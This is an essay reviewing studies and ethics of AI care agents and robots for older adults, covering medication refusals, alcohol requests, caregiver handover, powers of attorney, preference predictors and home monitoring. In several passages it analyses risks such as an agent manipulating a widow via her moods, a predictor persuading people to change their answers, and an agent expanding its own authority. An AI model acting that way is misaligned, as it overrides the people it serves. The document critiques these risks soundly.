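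The principle the program first learned was a form of soft paternalism, allowing a challenge only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous, for example because she misunderstood her condition or was in too much pain to think clearly. The robot's version drops this requirement and assumes that the patient is a competent adult. It would therefore email the doctor about a refusal that the widow fully understood and had thought through carefully.

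The assumption that the person is competent will often be doubtful. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses robots that would schedule medication reminders for people with mild cognitive impairment. It estimates that the condition affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Many of them can decide whether to take a tablet, but some can't, and the Andersons' robot doesn't score a person's ability to make that decision.

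A home agent built today would probably use a language model, so it could ask the widow why she is refusing and understand her answer. The Andersons' robot still has the advantage that its designers can trace each decision to the principle and cases behind it, and the widow could learn in advance what time it would contact her doctor. A language model might give a convincing explanation that isn't the real reason for what it did. A home agent could combine the two, using the model for conversation and a fixed rule, which the widow has seen and approved, to control the email.

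### Whisky and junk food

An agent can respect the widow's refusal of a tablet by doing nothing, but if it does nothing when she asks for a whisky, it overrules her.

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll on that question by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic whose doctor has told her to quit, and she can no longer fetch things for herself. Jack, 42, is severely obese, and his doctor has told him to eat healthily. A stroke has left him unable to move his right side. Emma tells her care robot to bring her a drink, and Jack tells his to bring him junk food.

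The poll received 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Almost half of those who said it should always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" if the patient didn't own it.

Respondents split evenly when the poll asked directly whether ownership should matter. This is compatible with the earlier answers, although Robohub contrasts the two. The fall in support from just over three quarters to just under half requires only a little more than a quarter of respondents to have switched to "never", and the half who thought ownership should matter could easily include all of them.

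The poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks. People chose whether to answer, and those who answer polls about robot ethics may know more about robots, or care more about controlling their own gadgets, than most people do. Each person also answered about both kinds of owner, which may have suggested that the answers ought to differ. Neither problem is likely to explain all of such a large drop, but both could have exaggerated it.

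Ownership is a poor guide to who should decide. A hospital that lends Emma a wheelchair has no right to decide whether she goes to the pub in it. The respondents may have been thinking about whom the robot works for, since a robot that a hospital sends home with a patient looks like part of her treatment. But a daughter who buys her mother a robot doesn't gain the right to plan her mother's meals.

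A better argument for refusing is that nobody has to help someone harm herself. Most people would say a human aide may refuse to pour whisky for an alcoholic. But an aide who refuses is acting on her own conscience, and Emma can ask a neighbour instead. A robot has no conscience to protect, so its refusal carries out the wishes of whoever set it up. Because Emma can't get to the cupboard, that refusal keeps the bottle from her as effectively as a lock would. If she is physically dependent on alcohol, cutting her off suddenly could also cause seizures.

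Some respondents suggested compromises. One wanted the robot to object once or twice and then obey. Another thought the patient and doctor should go through the programming together, which seems the best of the suggestions. Emma might ask the robot one morning, while sober, to bring her no more than two drinks that evening. If the robot then refused to bring a third, it would be carrying out her own decision, though she should be able to change the limit the next morning. If her doctor had set the limit without her, the same refusal would override her choice.

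Jack's case is harder to settle meal by meal, because no single burger will cause his next stroke. A robot that cooks everything he eats could make most meals healthy without refusing him anything, as long as it tells him what it is doing. Secretly swapping ingredients would deceive him, and he would probably taste the difference.

### Focus groups on stubborn people and stubborn robots

Draper and Sorell (2016) let people discuss what should happen next in a story, whereas the poll and the experiments asked people to judge a finished one. Their paper, *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, reports on 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some groups consisted of older people, some of caregivers and some of professional caregivers. The groups discussed a mobile robot with an arm, designed for people who think clearly but are becoming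 frail and forgetful.

| Person | What the robot does or could do | The conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, 78, has leg ulcers | Prompts her to walk, reminds her about antibiotics, fetches bottled water | Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen. She ignores the prompts and tells the nurse that she is moving more |
| Frank, 89, is frail | Could connect him to an online fishing forum | His daughter worries that he has only one friend. He says he is too old to make new ones |
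| Nina, 70, has had a stroke | Withholds help until she asks politely | She wants someone to reprogram it |
| Louis, 75, falls about once a week | Could alert his family to falls and block poker sites | His daughters-in-law want both. He wants neither |

Participants mostly tried to avoid taking sides. The older people tended to suggest compromises, such as giving Frank "a taste" of the forum and backing off if he disliked it. Caregivers relied on persuasion, and professional caregivers talked about negotiating, for example by letting Maria choose when to walk so that she wouldn't miss her favourite programme.

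The groups differed more when talking failed. Older people tended to think the person's own wishes should then prevail. Caregivers accepted that they might have to give in. Professional caregivers also accepted that they couldn't force anyone, but were less willing to give in, partly because they had other clients waiting. Overall, participants tended to put autonomy ahead of the other values, except in some cases where safety was at stake.

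Draper and Sorell had argued in an earlier paper that autonomy should come first, and they looked for their own list of values when they analysed the transcripts, which makes agreement easier to find. But they did not show participants their framework, and colleagues who had run the groups checked the coding for evidence against it, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect the researchers' views.

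The disagreement about Louis shows how conditional this respect for autonomy can be. One professional caregiver would have told him that alerts were "the bare minimum", and that without them "we can't support you staying at home any more". Louis may well agree, but mainly to avoid a care home. Other participants argued that people should accept what a robot does once they have agreed to have it. An older participant who made this argument about Maria explicitly assumed that nobody had threatened her with a care home if she refused. Louis's caregiver would be making that threat, so Louis's agreement would carry much less weight.

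Participants also based their answers on the job they imagined the robot doing. If it was a servant, it should do as it was told. If it was more like a nurse, it shouldn't help Louis gamble, because nobody expects a visiting nurse to suggest poker. Both comparisons are natural, but the second involves a mistake that the poll's respondents may also have made about ownership. A nurse goes home after half an hour and Louis can then play poker, but he never gets that chance if a robot lives with him and behaves like a nurse all day.

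#### How long may a robot keep asking?

Some participants saw it as an advantage that a robot can keep asking without becoming exhausted or demoralised, as human caregivers do. But a robot that repeats itself until Maria gives in has worn her down rather than persuaded her. One older participant disliked the idea of a robot that nagged Maria and also recorded whether she had moved, calling it "very Big Brother-ish".

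Participants thought, for practical as well as moral reasons, that pressure from a robot should have a time limit, after which the person's wishes should prevail. If the robot refused to bring Maria water in order to make her walk to the kitchen, and she refused to go, she could become dehydrated. A human nurse who tried this would see that it had failed and bring her a glass. So an agent should never withhold water, food or medicine to pressure someone into doing something else. Nina's robot would break this rule if it made her wait for a drink because she had asked rudely.

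Many participants doubted that a robot could persuade anyone, and wanted a human to do the explaining. Their doubt was fair for the robots they knew about. Language models are now fluent enough to argue with Maria for hours, so a time limit matters more now than it did then.

Caregivers, including professionals, expected older people to resist the robot. One thought his father would say "switch that device off". The older participants did not object to having a robot, and saw both advantages and things they wouldn't like in what it might do. Relatives who expect stubbornness may set up an agent to be firmer than necessary, so the older person should choose how often it repeats itself.

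### If the widow says no

The widow's agent should first ask why she doesn't want her tablet. She may say she has already taken it. If she has, a second dose could make her bleed, so the agent should check the packet or dispenser before saying anything more. If it still can't tell whether she took the tablet, it should offer to call a pharmacist and should not urge her to take another as a precaution.

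A woman who refuses her medicine may have noticed bruises on her arms and become frightened of bleeding. That is a sensible worry, and her doctor would want to hear about it. She hasn't forgotten the medicine, so more reminders would only annoy her. The agent could explain in a sentence what the medicine is for and offer to ring the surgery with her.

Or she may have weighed the risk of a stroke against the nuisance of the tablets and decided to stop. The agent should then ask whether it may tell her doctor, who can make sure she knows what she is giving up and perhaps offer a different medicine. If she says no to that too, the agent should drop the subject for the day.

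Some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly. For those, she and her doctor could agree beforehand on when the agent will contact the doctor even if she objects. They should decide this separately for each medicine, based on how likely and how serious the harm is. The message should include her reason for refusing, because a doctor who reads only that she has missed three doses may assume she forgot them and arrange more reminders.

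## Acting for someone who is losing the ability to decide

The widow can agree with her doctor on what should happen when she refuses a tablet, but only while she understands what the tablet is for. Chang and colleagues interviewed a 70-year-old woman with memory problems who wanted to settle far more than her medicines in advance. She compared the agent to a will, which a lawyer won't draw up for someone who is already mentally impaired, and thought "the bot should be part of your legal paperwork". The papers would set out how she wanted to live her last days, and the agent would have permission to take part in decisions about her money and health.

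Chang and colleagues suggest that people like her fear that whoever decides for them won't know what they want or won't act on it. This is plausible, but she is the only person they quote on the idea. Her husband, who also attended the interview, was the 65-year-old who thought an intelligent bot should take part in decisions. So the clearest support for giving an agent legal standing comes from one household, which may be unusually enthusiastic.

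### What people want from an advocate

Chang and colleagues imagine an agent that starts as a tool, becomes a coach and ends as an advocate, speaking up for the older person when she no longer can. Most participants assumed it could speak up without harming a fragile relationship. For example, the son who helped change his mother's will could be angry with the agent and still love his mother as much as before.

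That hope may be too optimistic. A son who suspects his mother got the agent to do it will probably be angry with both of them. The agent's owner may also have motives of its own. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study in Singapore by Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), one man said his trust would depend on who ran the bot and who owned it.

A 69-year-old man with memory problems wanted his family to meet twice, first without the agent to sort out their differences, and then with it to give it "a more coherent and unified set of instructions". This would spare the agent contradictory orders, but an agent that takes its instructions from a united family can't advocate for him against that family. If he lost the argument at the first meeting, his side would never reach the agent. He should also be able to instruct it alone, before the family does.

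### Whom should the agent work for?

Chang and colleagues asked people this question directly in their companion study, *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024). They drew 25 storyboards (16 main and nine secondary) in which an older person's interests conflict with her caregivers'. The scenes cover money, transport, socialising, physical safety, medication and appointments, and health. In one, an agent accompanies a woman to an appointment and her son later asks it about the visit.

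The researchers interviewed 18 healthy older adults, aged 62 to 90, and ten people in early cognitive decline, aged 60 to 78, together with their main caregivers. Each session lasted about an hour and covered two to nine storyboards. The team analysed the answers the same way as in the later study, so again there are no percentages.

Healthy participants wanted the agent to work for them at first and to decide things as they would. Participants already in decline wanted it to decide as their caregiver would, largely because they worried about being a burden. Both groups expected it to work increasingly for the caregiver as the older person declined. Participants with children expected the agent to eventually serve their children instead. Those without children imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to let it take control itself.

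Nobody in the study had been through such a handover, so these answers are predictions. Worry about being a burden is also an ambiguous reason for giving up control. The widow may want her daughter to get some rest and still not want her to choose where her mother lives.

The answers from people without children are the most troubling, because these people have the greatest need for someone to speak for them, and nobody may notice if the agent starts getting things wrong. Six of the 15 people in Sim and colleagues' study could not name a trusted person to act for them, so this situation is not rare. It would be better for a professional attorney or a volunteer who visits every month to have final authority, with the agent supplying the record of what the person said.

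### An advocate that changes sides

The two studies by Chang and colleagues are hard to reconcile. People in decline want an agent that asserts control on their behalf in one study, but expect it to end up working for their caregiver in the other.

Suppose the widow has told her agent for years that she wants to die at home. Her exhausted daughter now asks the agent to arrange a move to a care home. An agent acting as the widow's advocate would remind the daughter of her mother's wish and look into night carers, while one that had come to work for the daughter would book a viewing. It could also use what it knows about the widow's moods to raise the move when she is most likely to agree. Professional rules would stop a solicitor who had advised the mother from using her confidences against her in this way.

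Chang and colleagues leave open how an agent could advise the caregiver and advocate for the older person at once. Much of the difficulty goes away if the agent can take instructions from one person while serving the interests of another. It could follow the daughter's instructions about appointments and shopping while its duty stayed with the widow. That fits most of what participants said, since they mainly wanted to lighten the caregiver's load. It doesn't settle the question of the care home, where the daughter's rest conflicts with her mother's wish. In that case, the agent should state the widow's wish and leave the decision to a person.

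A handover should also protect what the person chose to keep private. The 86-year-old woman in Lee and colleagues' study has hidden from her son that neighbours help her dress. If her agent came to work for him, it should tell him what he needs to know from then on, such as who has a key, but it should not let him read five years of records that she kept from him while she could still decide.

### How would the handover begin?

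Chang and colleagues leave the measures and triggers for a change of affiliation to future work. This is a large gap, because their design depends on somebody knowing when that change should start.

Everyone who might judge whether the widow can still make her own decisions has a weakness. She may not notice her own decline. Her daughter sees it but may gain from taking over, or may be tired. A doctor is more neutral but might see her for only ten minutes on a good morning. The agent has the most information, but letting it decide would allow software to expand its own powers or its customer's. It is probably best for the agent to raise a concern, for someone the widow named earlier to request an assessment, and for a professional to carry it out.

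The evidence is also easy to misread. Two missed gas bills might mean that she can't manage money, or that the company changed its address. An infection can leave an older person badly confused for a week and then clear up. An agent that measured decline by how much her choices had changed would treat an ordinary change of mind as a symptom. If she began a new relationship at 80 and started spending her savings on holidays, the agent would probably raise an alarm.

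The handover should also cover only the decisions the widow can no longer make. Capacity is specific to each decision, so she might lose control of her investments and keep control of her visitors. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes software that could keep such distinctions by recording consent separately for each purpose, action and recipient. A language model can propose a step, but a separate program with fixed rules checks whether the step is permitted. Any change to the consent, the authorised contacts or the care plan needs a person's approval.

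Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted cases, including withdrawn consent and out-of-date records. It handled all 18 correctly, compared with two for a simple system that reacts to events and one for a planner without memory. Medda and Gong wrote both the software and the tests, and no patients took part, so the results are evidence only that software can follow such rules. They do show that designers can stop an agent from giving itself more authority, though designers still have to decide whose signature the agent should accept.

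Finally, the widow must be able to object. Few older adults in Wrigley's survey said that a helper had ever consented to data collection for them, so having someone else in charge would be new to most of them. She may forget that the handover happened, so the agent should tell her each time it acts on her daughter's instructions. Her objection should go to someone other than her daughter. The handover should also lapse after a few months unless someone renews it, so that a temporary decline doesn't end her control permanently. While a dispute lasts, her daughter could pay the bills but not sell the house.

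### Powers of attorney and other human arrangements

The law already has ways of acting for someone who cannot decide, and they divide authority between the person's earlier wishes, their present wishes and other people's judgement. The first three in the table are part of the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales. Supported decision-making grew out of disability rights and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

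| Arrangement | Who decides | On what basis | If she objects now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting power of attorney | A person she chose while she had capacity | Her best interests, within any instructions she gave | Her attorney must consider her objection but can overrule it if she lacks capacity for that decision |
| Advance decision | She did, earlier | Her own refusal of a specified treatment | Behaviour clearly inconsistent with the refusal can make it invalid |
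| Best-interests decision | Whoever is responsible for the act, or a court | Her welfare, past and present wishes, beliefs and values | Her objection counts but doesn't bind |
| Supported decision-making | She does, with helpers she trusts | Her own wishes | Her objection stands |

Other legal systems give different weight to the person's own wishes. Many American states tell whoever decides for a patient to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* calls this "substituted judgment" and contrasts it with choosing what is best for the patient's well-being. In Singapore, according to Sim and colleagues, a power of attorney takes effect only once the person has lost capacity. Doctors there need not follow the attorney or an advance care plan about resuscitation, but they must consider the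 patient's best interests.

An agent would fit most easily into supported decision-making. It could explain a choice in short sentences, raise it at the time of day when the widow is clearest, and patiently go over it again the next day. This would fit with English law, under which nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. But whoever explains the options can steer the choice, and she may find an agent's steering harder to resist than her daughter's, which she has had decades of practice in resisting.

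#### Can software hold the role?

In England and Wales, an AI agent cannot hold power of attorney. An attorney must be an adult or, for property and money only, a trust corporation (a company authorised to manage other people's assets). The same limits apply to deputies appointed by the Court of Protection. American power-of-attorney laws give the role to a "person", a term that includes companies but not computer programs. American law recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", but it treats the software as the tool of whoever uses it. Sim and colleagues conclude that an AI agent could act as a legal proxy only if regulators recognised it as one. No country's law seems to do so today.

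An ordinary authority to act for someone generally ends when that person loses capacity, which is why lasting powers of attorney exist. If the widow told her agent to manage her bills and did nothing else, its authority could lapse just when she came to depend on it.

The 70-year-old could still get much of what she wanted. She could appoint a person and, in the same document, instruct them to consult the agent's record of her wishes before any major decision. That person would still answer to a court, and the record would make it harder to claim that she never said what she wanted.

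### How well do relatives know what someone wants?

The case for an AI advocate depends partly on how well relatives speak for patients, and research suggests that they are mediocre at it. Researchers usually describe a future illness to a patient, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask a relative to guess her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 151 scenarios. Relatives guessed right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Relatives whom the patient had chosen did no better than those whom the law assigned, and talking about treatment beforehand made no significant difference.

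The results for dementia are similar. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% across studies and a range of 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one study of 14 pairs, in which relatives who had only heard a description of advanced dementia scored 33% and those who had watched a video of a patient with it scored 100%. The sample is far too small to trust, but people may well guess badly because they can't picture the illness.

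One of the studies that Clayton and colleagues reviewed covered preferences about residential care, which is closer to the widow's situation than resuscitation is. Relatives predicted the person's preference correctly 79.5% of the time when the person had no cognitive impairment, but only 62.5% of the time when the person had it and was more likely to need a relative to decide.

Even these percentages can flatter relatives. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, patients and relatives considered a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and relatives predicted the patient's answer with 96% accuracy. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of the relatives predicted that they would. Two groups who said yes that often would agree by chance in

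0.975² + 0.025² = 0.9513

or about 95% of cases. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the relatives filled:

(0.96 − 0.9513) ÷ (1 − 0.9513) = 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.18 is poor. A relative who knew nothing about the patient and always guessed yes would have scored 97.5%, slightly more than the real relatives did.

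People deciding for someone else sometimes guess wrong because their own wishes influence them, not only because they don't know the other person's. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people meant to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Others don't try to predict what the patient would choose. In a mostly American survey cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative*, 78% of those deciding for a patient focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences, an approach some patients would prefer.

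Often, though, the patient has already said what she wants, but her wishes haven't reached the doctor. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' expressed wishes matched the care orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. A man in Sim and colleagues' study said he panicked in his mother's last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing, although she had asked for a quiet death. An agent that simply showed the doctor her own words would have helped them both.

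### Software that predicts a person's wishes

If the widow never said what she wanted, software could try to infer it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the best-known proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about treatments and use traits such as age, religion and education to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Critics objected that doctors should be asking what the patient herself wants, but this method tells them what similar people want.

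In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model on the individual's own data in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The prediction might then reflect the widow's own preferences in a way that a survey can't. It could also relieve relatives who agonise over being solely responsible. A home agent would be well placed to make such a prediction because it might have years of her conversations.

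*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (the "P4" is the personalised predictor) argues that if there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, people can read it for themselves, and if there isn't, the model has nothing reliable to learn from. This is a little too simple, because the evidence might be scattered through ten years of messages that no daughter could search in an afternoon. But then the model is useful for finding dated quotations, which the daughter can judge, and its verdict adds little. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* accepts that some of the critics' concerns have weight, but denies that they are grounds for abandoning the idea.

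The data used to train the model also matters. *I Choose to Live, for Life Itself* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of home care in Seoul, found that formal records left out much of what patients said about their own lives. A model trained on such records would learn mainly what professionals thought worth writing down. A hospital project at the University of Washington starts with injury severity and medical history, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. It aims to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives already do. The researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to confirm it.

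In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a preference predictor, but a major theme was that they, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. A predictor used this way would advise the family, whereas Chang and colleagues' participants hoped for an advocate that would stand up to relatives.

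#### An agent trained to decide on resuscitation

Sim and colleagues let fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, try something close to a personal predictor. Participants entered what mattered to them and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. After each decision, an agent built on GPT-4o recommended an answer, and the participant said whether it was right. That feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

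Participants endorsed the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind. The agent matched people's original choices in only 56 cases (75%).

Even that figure overstates how well the agent understood the participants. In the round-by-round results, it recommended the person's previous choice in 57 of the 60 cases after the first scenario. It was right 44 times, and always repeating the previous choice would have been right 43 times. It failed mostly when a change in the illness changed the person's mind. That is a serious weakness in an advocate, because the widow's circumstances at 88 will differ from those in which she last gave an answer. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, and saw only the latest round, so a current model with a full history would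 probably do better.

Participants changed their minds in nine of the 19 cases where they and the agent had differed, and this is harder to blame on old software. Some may have learned something, and one woman said the bot gave her words for what she felt. But an agent that can talk people out of their answers while it records their wishes may advocate for its own suggestions. The agent should record what the widow wants before it offers any view, and keep that first answer even if she later changes it.

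Participants disagreed about how much authority such an agent should have. One woman preferred it to relatives who would want her kept alive no matter what. Another trusted it because she had trained it, but still wanted a human witness to the process. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that repeats and explains a person's wishes while humans make the decision, and they think this will be feasible within five to ten years.

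### When earlier wishes conflict with present ones

An accurate record of what the widow wanted doesn't help if she now wants something else. Suppose she has been a vegetarian for 50 years and told her agent never to order meat. She now has dementia, sees a ham sandwich on television and asks for one. The agent does her shopping, so it has to follow one instruction or the other.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a graver version of this problem in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. Dworkin supposed that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asked whether doctors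 should let her die of an infection they could easily cure.

Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished people's "experiential interests" in things they enjoy, such as sandwiches, from their "critical interests" in their life going well by their own standards, such as being a good parent or dying with dignity. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, but he thought the view she formed when she could still has authority, even if she is cheerful now. He called this "precedent autonomy".

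Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that this was an elegant theory but questionable policy. People who sign such documents usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and no one has to check their understanding as a doctor would before an operation. Many people also don't see their lives as a story that needs the right ending. And it is the present Margo who would die, though by all appearances she wants to keep living. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia breaks so many psychological ties between the earlier and present Margo that the earlier one was, in effect, deciding for someone else.

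The Singapore study gives some support to Dresser's first objection. Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one of their stated preferences during a single session, once they had to apply them to particular illnesses. Dworkin could answer that people revise their opinions about pain and cost more readily than their deepest values. The participants' lifestyle values were fairly stable, which fits that answer.

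The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them, even when they can't plan a whole life. This suggests that before ordering the ham sandwich, the agent could mention that she has always been a vegetarian. If she is horrified and no longer wants the ham, the old value is still hers and the agent has helped her act on it. If she shrugs and asks again, it should order the ham. Withholding food she is asking for would upset her today for the sake of a principle she no longer recognises, though Dworkin might disagree.

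The care home is a more serious matter, and the reason for her earlier wish matters more than its wording. Suppose the widow said "never put me in a home" because she expected to be lonely there. She is now frightened in her own house every night and keeps asking where everybody is. Her instruction relied on a prediction about how she would feel that turned out to be wrong, so even on Dworkin's view there is little reason to follow it. If she said it because she had promised her husband that she would die in the house they built, Dworkin would give it far more weight. An agent that records only "no care home" can't tell her daughter which reason she had, so it should ask why while the widow can still explain.

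## Who draws the line where

People disagree about how far an agent may go, and Chang and colleagues think the answer changes with health. In their storyboard study, healthy older adults wanted a quiet tool that they controlled. Those with memory problems wanted a visible agent that would act for them, and caregivers wanted to make the final decisions.

Designers call technology "unremarkable" when it fits into people's routines so well that they stop noticing it. A healthy 64-year-old woman described such an agent as a backup, "another check" on her as she got older. A 71-year-old man thought an agent "can only do what you tell 'em". For someone in decline, the agent would become "remarkable", joining family discussions and speaking up for the person. One 64-year-old woman also wanted it to ask her every day how her memory was doing. Caregivers wanted control because they felt ultimately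 responsible, though they disagreed about how much an intelligent agent could decide.

### Refusing an agent now and wanting it later

Many healthy participants feared that accepting an agent would make them more likely to develop dementia, just as a fall detector might make them more likely to fall. Taken literally, this is superstition, although someone who lets an agent handle all her bills and appointments might get out of practice. Chang and colleagues interpret the resistance mainly as denial and compare it to putting off making a will.

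Yet when healthy participants imagined needing help one day, they pictured an agent that already knew them intimately. Chang and colleagues call this a paradox, because an agent that learns about someone over many years has to be in place before they decline. People with memory problems and their caregivers were more willing to start early. A 72-year-old husband wanted an agent by the time memory difficulties became noticeable. His wife thought it wise to get one before any decline, although she was also the woman who feared it would "rat you out" about her driving.

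The healthy participants' resistance may be more sensible than the word "denial" suggests. A woman who starts using an agent at 70 gives up some privacy immediately in return for help she may never need.

Chang and colleagues suggest introducing the agent decades earlier, perhaps when a couple's children start school and the family needs help with its calendar. It could learn in the background and take on care later. This solves the timing problem, but someone who accepts help with a family calendar at 40 hasn't consented to having the agent judge her memory at 75. The agent should ask again before it uses what it has learned for a new purpose.

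There may also be a simpler way round the paradox. If the widow had kept years of emails, calendars and bank statements, a current language model could learn about her from them in an afternoon. She would need to give permission while she still understood what she was agreeing to, but she wouldn't have to live with an agent in the meantime. The agent would still miss habits that leave no written trace, such as when she usually gets up.

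### Does health explain the difference?

The study can't show that declining health changes what people want. The healthy participants saw only healthy characters, and they might have wanted a more active agent for someone who was losing her memory. The participants with memory problems also had their caregivers beside them. A man may sincerely want an agent to spare his wife some work, but he is more likely to say so when she is in the room.

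The two groups also overlapped, since nearly half of the "healthy" participants reported memory problems. But seven of the nine people in decline said they needed help with daily cognitive tasks, compared with four of the 15 healthy participants who answered that question.

Besides memory, the groups differed in living arrangements and age. Seven of the ten healthy participants who described their household lived alone, but only one of the nine people in decline did. Someone who lives with her caregiver sees every day how much work she causes, which might explain why this group wanted an agent to share it. The people in decline were also nearly four years younger on average (70 versus 74), so they may have been more used to technology.

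The published quotations are thin evidence that people in decline want an advocate. Only two of them argue for one at any length, the 70-year-old who wanted the bot in her legal paperwork and the 69-year-old who wanted it at a family meeting. The best example of an agent standing up to relatives came from a woman in the healthy group, who told the story of the friend whose son had changed her will. Chang and colleagues write that most people with memory problems wanted a visible agent, so there were presumably others, but they give no tallies for any storyboard. They acknowledge that other variables might explain the differences between the groups.

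Boise, Wild and colleagues (2013), in *Willingness of older adults to share data and privacy concerns*, compared people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and people with normal cognition more directly and found few differences. Their participants had real monitoring systems at home, and most were willing to share the information with family and doctors. This is better evidence than reactions to a storyboard, but it concerns sharing data, and people might feel differently about who controls an agent. People who volunteer for a monitoring study are also probably more relaxed about monitoring than most. To settle the question, researchers would need to test everyone's memory, interview them alone and show them all the same characters.

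### Sharing information one can't understand

Chang and colleagues mention an earlier result that seems to conflict with theirs. Li, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy vs. Awareness*, found that older people with MCI hesitated to share data they didn't understand, which suggests they weren't eager to hand over control.

The study compared three ways of showing adult children what a parent is doing at home: ordinary video, a floor plan with a star marking the parent's position, and abstract art generated from the same location data. In separate sessions, five older adults and five younger relatives watched short clips of a researcher eating, sleeping, falling or using the toilet. The older adults then rated, from 0 to 2, how comfortable they would be sharing each clip with their children. The floor plan averaged 1.69, the video 1.31 and the art 1.30.

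The researchers had expected the art to seem the most private because it was so hard to interpret. The older adults identified the activity only 11% of the time, but this made some of them suspicious. "Do my kids understand this?" one parent asked. The younger relatives recognised only sleep in the art.

So the reluctance was about an unreadable picture, and nearly all the older people in the study saw nothing wrong with sharing their location at home. Chang and colleagues offer another plausible explanation: people may hesitate to share data they don't understand but still delegate control to an agent they regard as their own caregiver or advocate. This part of the study is too weak to refute that claim, because it had only five older adults and no healthy comparison group, and the paper mentions MCI only in its discussion, without describing any diagnosis. But it does suggest that an agent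 that reports to the widow's daughter should show the widow the same report.

The researchers also asked people how private or important various activities were. Showering scored high on both, but parents' wish for privacy and children's wish for information don't always conflict here. One younger relative who had rated it "very important" explained that she didn't care what her relative did in the bathroom and only worried about a slip on the wet floor. A fall alarm would give her what she wanted without reporting any showers.

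### What parents and children misjudge

One member of a focus group in the same study said they would accept cameras "if I reach a stage where I need to be watched". Families may disagree about when that stage has come. Another parent had eventually agreed to cameras but kept switching them off by hand, and saw no need for the extra ones their child wanted near the stairs.

Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 American women who received Meals on Wheels and, separately, an adult child of ten of them. The women lived alone, had several chronic conditions and showed no signs of dementia. The interviewer described how three technologies might be used for a fictional woman called Theresa, then asked participants what they would want for themselves or their own mother.

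| Technology | Mothers open to it | Children open to it | Pairs who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| Activity sensors at home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| Camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 |

The last column follows from the other two because whenever a pair disagreed, the child was in favour and the mother was against. With only ten pairs, one or three disagreements in the same direction could easily be chance, but the six about cameras are less likely to be. If mothers and children were equally likely to be the one in favour, all six would go the same way in only about one study in 32.

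The children misjudged their mothers. All ten thought their mothers wouldn't understand what the devices did, but after a short description every mother could explain all three in her own words. Seven of the children thought full understanding wasn't important. One mother said that sensors would make Theresa feel "like it's the Gestapo checking on her", while her daughter predicted that she "wouldn't mind any of it". Three children who were already considering a camera said it wouldn't affect privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy.

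Both generations described privacy as being alone, unwatched and free to do as one likes, but the mothers had more to lose from being watched. One was afraid a camera would catch her taking forbidden food from the fridge. Most of the mothers worried about keeping romantic relationships private. One of them, who had rejected the sensors, said at the end of her interview that she was in love.

Nine of the ten children were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring. One of them, a son, would have found the same technology "too far" for himself. Nobody tested whether they were right. They may have been, since one mother told herself she ought to appreciate her children's concern. But the parent who kept switching off the cameras had also agreed to them, so a parent who accepts a device may not leave it on.

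Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, interviewed 26 only children living in Europe, 22 of whom had parents in China. With no siblings to look in on their parents, they had a strong reason to want monitoring. Still, many put their parents' wishes ahead of safety and considered secret installation disrespectful. A few would install devices secretly if a parent was seriously ill or could no longer judge the situation. One of them might hide sensors from a mother with dementia but would never use a camera, because to this participant that would be like a prison.

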